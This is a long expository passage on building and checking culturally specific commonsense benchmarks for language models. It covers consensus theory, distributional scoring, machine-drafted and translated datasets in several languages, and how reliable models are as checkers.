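Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied consensus theory to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values. They used 146 questions in 12 areas, with data from five ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five less diverse ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). They also asked ten language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, to answer as someone from each country would, using six different prompts for each model.

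When Pothugunta and Lalor analyzed people and models together, some models had higher competence than the average person in several areas, including corruption and religious values. They warn that this does not mean the models knew the culture better. Competence here measures closeness to the consensus. A model that gives the most typical answer to every question will score higher than nearly any real person, since almost everyone is unusual in some way. The two people from the small religious group lost points because their answers differed from the consensus.

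They then analyzed people and models separately to see whether the two groups reached the same consensus and whose was stronger. The table gives results for four areas, with the diverse countries first in each cell. A positive number in the last column means the models agreed with each other more than people did.

| Area | Questions with the same consensus answer | Variation explained by the first factor, models minus people (percentage points) |
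|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100%; 80% | +16.7; +17.6 |
| Corruption | 80%; 88% | +22.8; +12.1 |
| Science and technology | 36%; 48% | +20.2; +15.0 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%; 36% | −3.1; −30.5 |

On religion and corruption, the models' consensus mostly matched people's, but the models' answers overstated how much people agree. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other, but their answers often differed from people's. Agreement among models therefore doesn't reliably show that an answer key is correct.

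Part of the models' extra agreement may come from the study's design, which treated each model's six sets of answers as six respondents, although they are hardly independent. Some areas also had few questions. The paper lists five about corruption, so 80 percent means four out of five.

The results on well-being show how easily researchers can apply consensus theory to the wrong kind of question. These items ask how often a family went without food, medicine or a cash income in the past year. People answer from their own experience, so there is no shared answer key, and the theory would rate a family as less competent if it went hungry while its neighbors did not. Before using the theory, dataset builders should check that each question is about something people could know about their culture.

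Pothugunta and Lalor calculated each consensus answer as a weighted average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. They acknowledge that this is a shortcut. If half the respondents choose 1 and half choose 4, the average is 2.5, and rounding produces an answer that nobody gave.

### Keeping all the answers

Some researchers argue against reducing the answers to a single key at all. *Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of boiling water. Most people would assume the water is for tea or cooking, but where clean water is scarce, people may boil it to kill germs. A key with only the most common answer would mark the others wrong.

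They built a dataset of 101 everyday situations with one detail missing, such as the purpose, place or tool, and collected 100 answers for each. They grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "kettle" and "teapot", and calculated each group's share. A model also answers many times, and its score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

divergence = sum over all answers of (people's share × ln(people's share ÷ model's share))

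A perfect match scores 0, and higher numbers are worse. In the following invented example, 100 people name a wedding gift.

| | Cash | Household goods | Jewelry | Marked by a single key ("cash") | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | 0 |
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 5% | Right | 0.36 |
| Model B | 42% | 48% | 10% | Wrong | 0.07 |

Model B has a much better idea of what people bring, but a test with a single key would prefer Model A.

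The practical objection to scoring against a distribution of answers is that the scoring rules are harder to apply and interpret. Someone has to decide which answers belong together, and when two experts grouped them independently, their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The formula also fails if a model never gives an answer that people gave, so Cheng and colleagues added one imaginary answer to every group. Most readers also find a score of 0.36 harder to interpret than "72 percent correct".

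A simpler rule is to give each answer credit equal to the share of people who gave it. In the wedding example, a model that always says "cash" would average 0.60, while one that varies its answers exactly as people do would average only 0.46. Less common answers earn some credit, but always giving the most common one still scores best. A guest asking what to bring may want the most common answer, but the rule is a poor test of whether a model knows that families differ. Allowing several gold answers, as CulturalBench does, is easier to explain but leaves out the less common customs.

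Distributions also need many more answers. Cheng and colleagues calculated that 100 answers per question would keep the sampling error acceptably small for questions with up to eight groups of answers. They paid $0.15 per answer, or $15 per question. With only five annotators, each person accounts for 20 percent of the distribution. Yes-or-no statements need fewer people because they have only one share to estimate and no answers to group. With roughly 23 raters per statement, as in the data of Nguyen and colleagues, the standard error is still about ten percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

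A dataset that keeps every answer still leaves out people who were never asked. All of Cheng and colleagues' annotators lived in the United States, despite the example of unsafe water. As with plausibility ratings, dataset builders also have to keep each country's answers separate.

Even a dataset builder with only five answers per question can publish them individually, along with any background details the annotators agreed to share. Other researchers can then try a different threshold or look for a second answer key, which they can't do if the dataset contains only the gold answers.

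## Using translation or language models in place of local annotators

Most dataset builders can't afford 100 answers per question, and in some countries they struggle to find five annotators. They can save work by translating an existing dataset, or by having a language model draft questions or check finished ones. How well this works depends on the task, but even more on the language.

### Machine-written questions in Indonesian and Sundanese

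In late 2023, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues compared questions written by people with two kinds of machine-written questions in Indonesian, the national language, and Sundanese, a regional language of West Java (*Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, 2024). Sundanese has 34 million speakers but little text for training models.

For the human-written set, the researchers recruited 12 annotators, six per language. One came from Bali and the rest from Java, and all had lived for at least 15 years in a region where people speak the language they worked in. The researchers supplied 150 concepts in each of five categories: food, places, culture, history and activities. For every concept, two annotators each wrote a question, and the other five in their language group answered each one. Reviewers sent faulty questions back for correction. The final set had about 1,500 questions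 per language.

The first machine method adapted items from CommonsenseQA. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out concepts that did not suit Indonesia by answering questions such as whether snow can be found in West Java. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the items in Indonesian, and Google's translation service translated them into Sundanese. The researchers went through Indonesian because 90 percent of a trial sample adapted directly into Sundanese contained errors. In one, a bald eagle became a *garuda puspa*, or "eagle flower", which does not exist.

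For the second method, GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions directly in each language, using the same concepts as the annotators. Putri and colleagues then reviewed 158 adapted and 300 generated items per language, counting any error, including typos.

| | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted items: questions without errors | 75% | 15% |
| Generated items: questions without errors | 69% | 51% |
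| Adapted items: answer options without errors | 63% | 39% |
| Generated items: answer options without errors | 93% | 59% |

In Indonesian, generating questions worked better than it appears from the table, because more than half of the faulty questions had only typos or similar slips. The Sundanese errors were more serious, because 41 percent of the adapted questions had mistranslations and 32 percent of the generated items had options in the wrong language. A usable item needs both a sound question and sound options, so at most 51 percent of the generated Sundanese items were free of errors, and probably far fewer.

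Putri and colleagues give no comparable figure for human first drafts because reviewers had already corrected the human-written questions. The results show how much correction the machine drafts needed, but not how much more they needed than human drafts.

### From snow to volcanic ash

When GPT-4 Turbo adapted the CommonsenseQA items, it replaced snow with volcanic ashfall and a beaver with a Komodo dragon. Putri and colleagues counted both replacements as correct because they exist and are relevant to Indonesia. Whether such a replacement works depends on the question. Ash can replace snow in a question about what covers a road, but not in one about what children build figures from, and a Komodo dragon cannot replace a beaver in a question about building dams.

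The model also overused the Komodo dragon. The researchers suggest that it had limited knowledge of Indonesia or defaulted to one answer when an English concept had no direct equivalent. A reviewer checking items one at a time could easily miss this, because each question about a Komodo dragon may be fine by itself. Builders should also count how often each concept appears across the dataset.

The generated questions didn't have this problem because people had chosen the concepts, but these questions were often less specific than the human-written ones. Given *kerupuk* (crackers), annotators could ask about a particular kind, *kerupuk rambak*, while GPT-4 Turbo asked what crackers are usually made of. The human-written questions also contained more distinct words (8,596 compared with 6,677), but this is weaker evidence of variety because there were a third more human-written questions.

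Most of the models tested scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, most likely because a model can answer a general question about crackers without knowing much about Indonesia. Familiar wording may also have helped. The gap tended to be smaller for stronger models and was especially noticeable for MistralOrca, a mainly English model fine-tuned on GPT-4 output. Testing with only the generated questions would have overestimated what the weaker models knew.

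### Newer drafts with local checkers

Later models write much better drafts. For *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote short texts about eight Southeast Asian countries in English and a local language. It also wrote statements that followed from each text, contradicted it or did neither. In one item, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the statement is that he bought bedding. The correct label is "contradiction", because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

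The researchers recruited 27 checkers from the eight countries. In three rounds of review, their agreement was 0.97, 0.99 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The checkers' average rating of the items' cultural relevance rose from 4.15 to 4.47 out of 5 as the researchers improved the prompts and replaced easy items. The checkers changed 8.89 percent of the labels and flagged 1.48 percent of the items for other problems.

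This is strong evidence that a recent model can write fluent drafts in languages such as Thai, Khmer and Burmese. The high agreement is less informative about the answers because the checkers, like INDICA's reviewers, reviewed judgments that a model had already made.

GPT-5.2 also had help that it would not have with many customs. It worked from Wikipedia summaries, and people had first removed topics unrelated to each country. The topics include landmarks, politics and companies such as Singtel, so many items test facts that people look up. Chomphooyod and colleagues therefore do not show how well GPT-5.2 would write about what guests bring to a village wedding, which may have no Wikipedia article.

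Chomphooyod and colleagues also filtered the model's items to remove those that could be solved from their wording alone. They kept only items that two simpler models got wrong, which left 492 of 23,712 in the first round. But this filter favors mislabeled items, because a model that answers them sensibly will be marked wrong. That may be one reason the checkers had to change about one label in 11. Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the items.

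### A model that helps write its own test

*mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024), a version of CommonsenseQA in eight languages, used the same model to write questions and to decide which ones needed checking. This greatly reduces cost but makes that model's score on the dataset hard to interpret.

GPT-3.5 wrote each question from linked concepts in ConceptNet, improved the wording and added two distractors. The same model then tried to answer the question. If it chose the gold answer, the question went into the dataset as "easy" without a human check. Otherwise, two crowd workers checked the question, and it went in as "hard" if both accepted the gold answer. About three-quarters of the test questions are "easy".

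The table compares the share of easy questions in five of the languages with scores on the whole test. The human scores come from majority votes by five new workers on 100 questions per language.

| Language | Easy questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79% | 77% | 81% | 93% |
| Japanese | 76% | 77% | 77% | 95% |
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 66% | 87% |
| German | 82% | 81% | 81% | 96% |
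| Russian | 54% | 53% | 48% | 94% |

GPT-3.5's score in each language is almost the same as the share of questions it had answered correctly while the dataset was being built. Its 53 percent in Russian is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge of Russia. The score would have been higher if the crowd workers had rejected more of the hard questions. GPT-4, the stronger model, scored lower in Russian, perhaps because the filter had not selected any questions that GPT-4 was known to answer correctly.

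Mistakes in the answer key are harder to find. If GPT-3.5 were wrong about who pays for a wedding in Brazil, it could write the error into the gold answer and later choose that same answer. The question would then enter the dataset without anyone in Brazil seeing it. The human scores suggest that most gold answers are acceptable, but when one is wrong, a model that makes the same error would get credit for it.

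A dataset builder can reduce this risk by using different systems to write and check the questions, and by having people review some of the questions on which the systems agree. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes such a procedure for Turkish data, in which human annotators label every item on which a classifier and a language model disagree, and spot-check the rest. Spot checks are essential for questions about customs because different models often have the same gaps in knowledge.

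### Translating questions and writing local ones

Translating a dataset avoids having to invent questions, but it keeps the original choice of topics. *XCOPA* is a translation of COPA, an English dataset in which the test-taker reads a sentence and chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) hired one translator for each of its 11 languages, including Haitian Creole and Eastern Apurímac Quechua.

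The translators could adapt concepts that had no local equivalent. They first tried to paraphrase, then looked for a similar concept, and borrowed the foreign word only as a last resort. In Tamil and Haitian Creole, for example, "faucet" became "pipe". Other troublesome concepts included parking meters, mortgages and a judge's gavel. Changing a noun works for a faucet, but a question about American court procedure keeps that subject when translated.

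Each translator also answered the English version of each question before translating it. On average, only 2.4 percent of their answers to the test questions differed from the majority answer of the 11 translators. The selection of questions is a more likely explanation for this than common sense varying little between countries. When four Italians answered the Italian version, their agreement was 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.911 among the 11 translators. People from 11 language communities disagreed hardly more than people from one, which means that few of the questions can depend on local customs. The translators were also reading about American scenes and may have answered with that setting in mind.

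Ponti and colleagues used the majority answer even when a translator disagreed, and marked those questions in the dataset. The Quechua translator disagreed most often, on about 26 of the 500 test questions. The researchers attributed 14 of the 16 disagreements they examined to ambiguity unrelated to culture, so the rule was usually harmless. For a question about customs, however, it would let translators from ten other places overrule the only person from the place in question.

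For *COPAL-ID*, Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues (2023) kept the format of COPA but had five Indonesians familiar with life in Jakarta write new questions. In one, a child gets into UI, a leading university, and the test-taker chooses what the family eats. The answer is yellow rice, which Indonesians often serve at celebrations, and the wrong option is another rice dish, *nasi uduk*. In another, a man updates his KK, which lists the members of his household. The more likely cause is that he has just married, not that he has graduated.

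Two other writers answered each question without seeing the gold answer. If either chose the wrong option or had concerns, the whole group discussed the question. New annotators then got about 95 percent of the finished questions right, so the questions were easy for people who knew Jakarta.

GPT-4 scored 97.2 percent on the translated Indonesian part of *XCOPA* and 92.1 percent on *COPAL-ID*, while ChatGPT scored 90.8 and 76.7 percent. Both models are now long out of date, but the comparison shows how a translated test can hide a gap in local knowledge. That gap is not limited to customs. Only about half of the 559 questions in *COPAL-ID* involve a custom, and many of the others depend on local terms or figures of speech.

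When Wibowo and colleagues also machine-translated their questions into English, the score of Sailor-7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, fell from 73.9 to 59.6 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. Translation can remove the distinction that a question tests. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a Japanese question about how an elderly person would refer to themselves. The five options are different words for "I", and all become "me" in English.

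### Faithful translations of foreign customs

Machine translation can also introduce errors that make items unusable. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, three researchers with training in Icelandic linguistics reviewed samples from 12 Icelandic datasets. They found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag. By contrast, they found no severely flawed items among 109 from a version of WinoGrande, another commonsense dataset, that people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

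A builder can't always tell from a dataset's description how it was translated. The Belebele paper reports that expert translators translated its multilingual reading test without machine translation. But in one Icelandic item whose options are all places, the correct answer, Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. Icelandic researchers concluded that some translators had probably used machine translation anyway.

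The evidence on Turkish is more mixed. In *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages* (Cengiz, Sever and colleagues, 2025), 31 annotators reviewed 100 items from each of 17 datasets, with three people per item. They checked whether the answers were correct, the language was sound and the content suited life in Turkey, so measurements in feet or gallons counted against an item. About 70 percent of the datasets did not meet the study's standard, which required at least 90 percent of items to pass each of six criteria.

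Some of the 17 datasets came from Turkish tweets or Turkish how-to articles, and a dataset could fail because of its grammar alone, so the share that failed is not a failure rate for translation. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* describes an earlier study that found Amazon's translation service had produced good Turkish versions of SNLI and a similar dataset. In that study, four annotators reviewed 500 sets of examples and checked that the sentences were still related in the same way.

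Both findings can be true. SNLI's item about a boy with a bat could pass a translation check and still be labeled as supporting the conclusion that he is playing baseball, although few Turkish readers play the game. To find such items, reviewers have to read the translation without the English original and answer for their own country. *TabiBERT* (2025), which presents a Turkish language model and a set of tests for it, defends machine translation where Turkish data are scarce, as in code search. That is reasonable for code, which works the same way everywhere, but the argument does not extend to customs.

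### Predicting results on local tests

A translated test could still be useful if it ranked models in the same order as a local one. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined this with 29 models in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. They compared machine translations of MMLU, an English test of mostly academic subjects, with tests written in those languages.

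Similar rankings are not enough to show that a translated test works, because strong models tend to do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tried to predict each model's score on the local test from its size and its ability to read the language, and then added its score on the translated test:

local score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × reading score + *d* × translated-test score

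If the last term clearly improves the predictions, the translated test provides information that the other two measures do not. The term clearly improved them in four of the seven comparisons, and this result held when the researchers left out any one family of models. Two comparisons gave weaker evidence, and one showed no clear benefit. The table shows four of the seven comparisons. Ranking agreement is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

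| Local test | Ranking agreement | Does the translated test add information? |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | Yes |
| Norwegian quizzes on culture, geography and news | 0.85 | Yes |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | Weak evidence |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | No clear sign |

An agreement of 0.89 means that the two tests put about 95 percent of model pairs in the same order, while 0.51 means about 76 percent. The test of Swedish facts was also the only one without answer options, so its format may explain part of the difference.

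None of these are commonsense tests, and MMLU shares many subjects with school and university exams. The results suggest that a translated test is most useful when its subjects overlap with those of the local test. A translated test of American customs would overlap less with a test of Estonian customs than one physics exam does with another.

A translated test can rank models correctly in Indonesian without showing how often they will fail on local questions. GPT-4 came first and ChatGPT second on both the translated *XCOPA* and *COPAL-ID*, but the *XCOPA* results did not show that ChatGPT would get nearly a quarter of *COPAL-ID*'s local questions wrong.

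### Language models as checkers

Every item needs checking, however it was written, so automating this step is tempting. Models do well at some simple checks. Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether exam and quiz questions required knowledge of a particular culture or region. On 500 questions written in the five local languages, its judgment matched the majority of three professional annotators 90.6 percent of the time. It identified 96 percent of the questions the annotators considered culturally sensitive.

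The model did worse on questions that came from English. It was right 73.3 percent of the time and caught only 62 percent of the sensitive questions, which a builder has to find before translating an American dataset. An assumption about American life may be harder to notice than a Swedish place name, which makes a question look local. If people reviewed only the questions the model flagged, they would miss nearly four in ten of those that needed attention.

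Judging whether content is right for a culture is harder than noticing that it is local. Cengiz and colleagues found that three models from 2024 were less effective than people, particularly at judging cultural common sense. GPT-4o's judgments of regional answers in INDICA also needed many corrections. *UPDESH* (2025), a project to create training data in 13 Indian languages, combined a model's ratings with those of native speakers because the researchers doubted that the model could reliably judge culturally sensitive content.

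*JuICE* provides the most detailed test of newer models. Language models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers and assigned two to each text to mark its cultural and linguistic errors. Two models also marked the errors in each text. A marked error counted only if the people who reviewed it agreed that it was an error.

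Many of the errors would be hard to find by checking the stories against a list of facts. One story described jasmine as a pleasant smell in an Indonesian city, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. In a story set in Bangladesh, a character went to a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall that local readers would have expected.

The researchers then measured how well other models found these errors. Precision is the share of the passages marked by a model that really contain an error, and recall is the share of the real errors that it marks. The F1 score combines the two:

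F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that marked every sentence would have perfect recall but poor precision, and so a low F1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, with a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. In texts with 100 errors, it would mark about 119 passages, of which 55 would be real errors and 64 false alarms.

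Even this result may overstate the models' ability, because an earlier Gemini model and GPT-5.1 had first found some of the errors in the reference set. No model caught more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found. The models were worst at noticing when a text was missing something important. The six best models found only 19 to 31 percent of such errors.

The figures do not apply directly to commonsense datasets. A question with four options is much shorter than a story, so errors are easier to spot. Some false alarms may have been real errors that the native speakers missed, and a single local checker would also have missed some. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A builder who wants to use a newer model should first have it check a few hundred items that local people have already reviewed, including some with known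 errors.

Better instructions are unlikely to solve the problem. Gemma 4 31B was the best of the main open-weight models the researchers tested, and giving it definitions and examples of each type of error increased its F1 only from 0.43 to 0.44. It found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

### Dividing the work

The price per question alone can exaggerate the savings. Sakai and colleagues spent $0.002 per question on *mCSQA*, compared with $0.33 for CommonsenseQA. Putri and colleagues paid a little over $1 for each human-written question, and Ponti and colleagues paid their translators the equivalent of 30 to 50 pence. *mCSQA* was so cheap mainly because people never saw most of the questions, and checking the others still took up more than half of the cost.

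Proper checking removes much of the cost advantage of machine drafts. Chomphooyod and colleagues paid their checkers $17 an hour. At that rate, having three people check an item for one minute each costs $0.85, nearly as much as Putri and colleagues spent to write and check a question by hand. Machine drafts save more when items are slow to write, such as those that need a long context, or when checkers seldom have to rewrite the drafts. Among the groups that drafted *Global PIQA* items with models, those that reported the outcome discarded most of the drafts.

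The savings are also smallest for languages with few speakers online, because models write these languages worst. Builders need the savings most there, since local annotators are hardest to find. Putri and colleagues expected models to have even more trouble with Buginese and Toba Batak than with Sundanese. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap, but *SEA-NLI* mostly covers national languages, which have far more written material.

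The evidence supports different uses for different tasks.

| Task | Can a model take it over? | Work left for local people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | No | List the customs that matter and remove repeated or stereotypical ones |
| Drafting questions on chosen topics | Largely, in languages that models write well | Correct or reject every draft |
| Translating physical or general items | Largely, in the same languages | Read the translation without the original |
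| Translating items about customs | Only the wording | Replace the custom and supply a new gold answer |
| Flagging culture-specific items | As a first pass | Review flagged items and a sample of the rest |
| Deciding the gold answer | No | Answer independently, before seeing the model's answer |
| Final check | No | Check every item in a test set |

If a model's answer differs from the gold answer people have given, someone can recheck the item for a typo or a second interpretation. The dataset builder should not count the model as another annotator, because its answer is not evidence of what people in the country do.

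Dataset builders who use machine drafts should name the model that wrote them and report that model's score separately from other models' scores. Putri and colleagues also advise reporting scores on machine-written questions alongside scores on human-written ones. Even a few hundred human-written questions on the same topics would show whether the machine-written ones are too easy.
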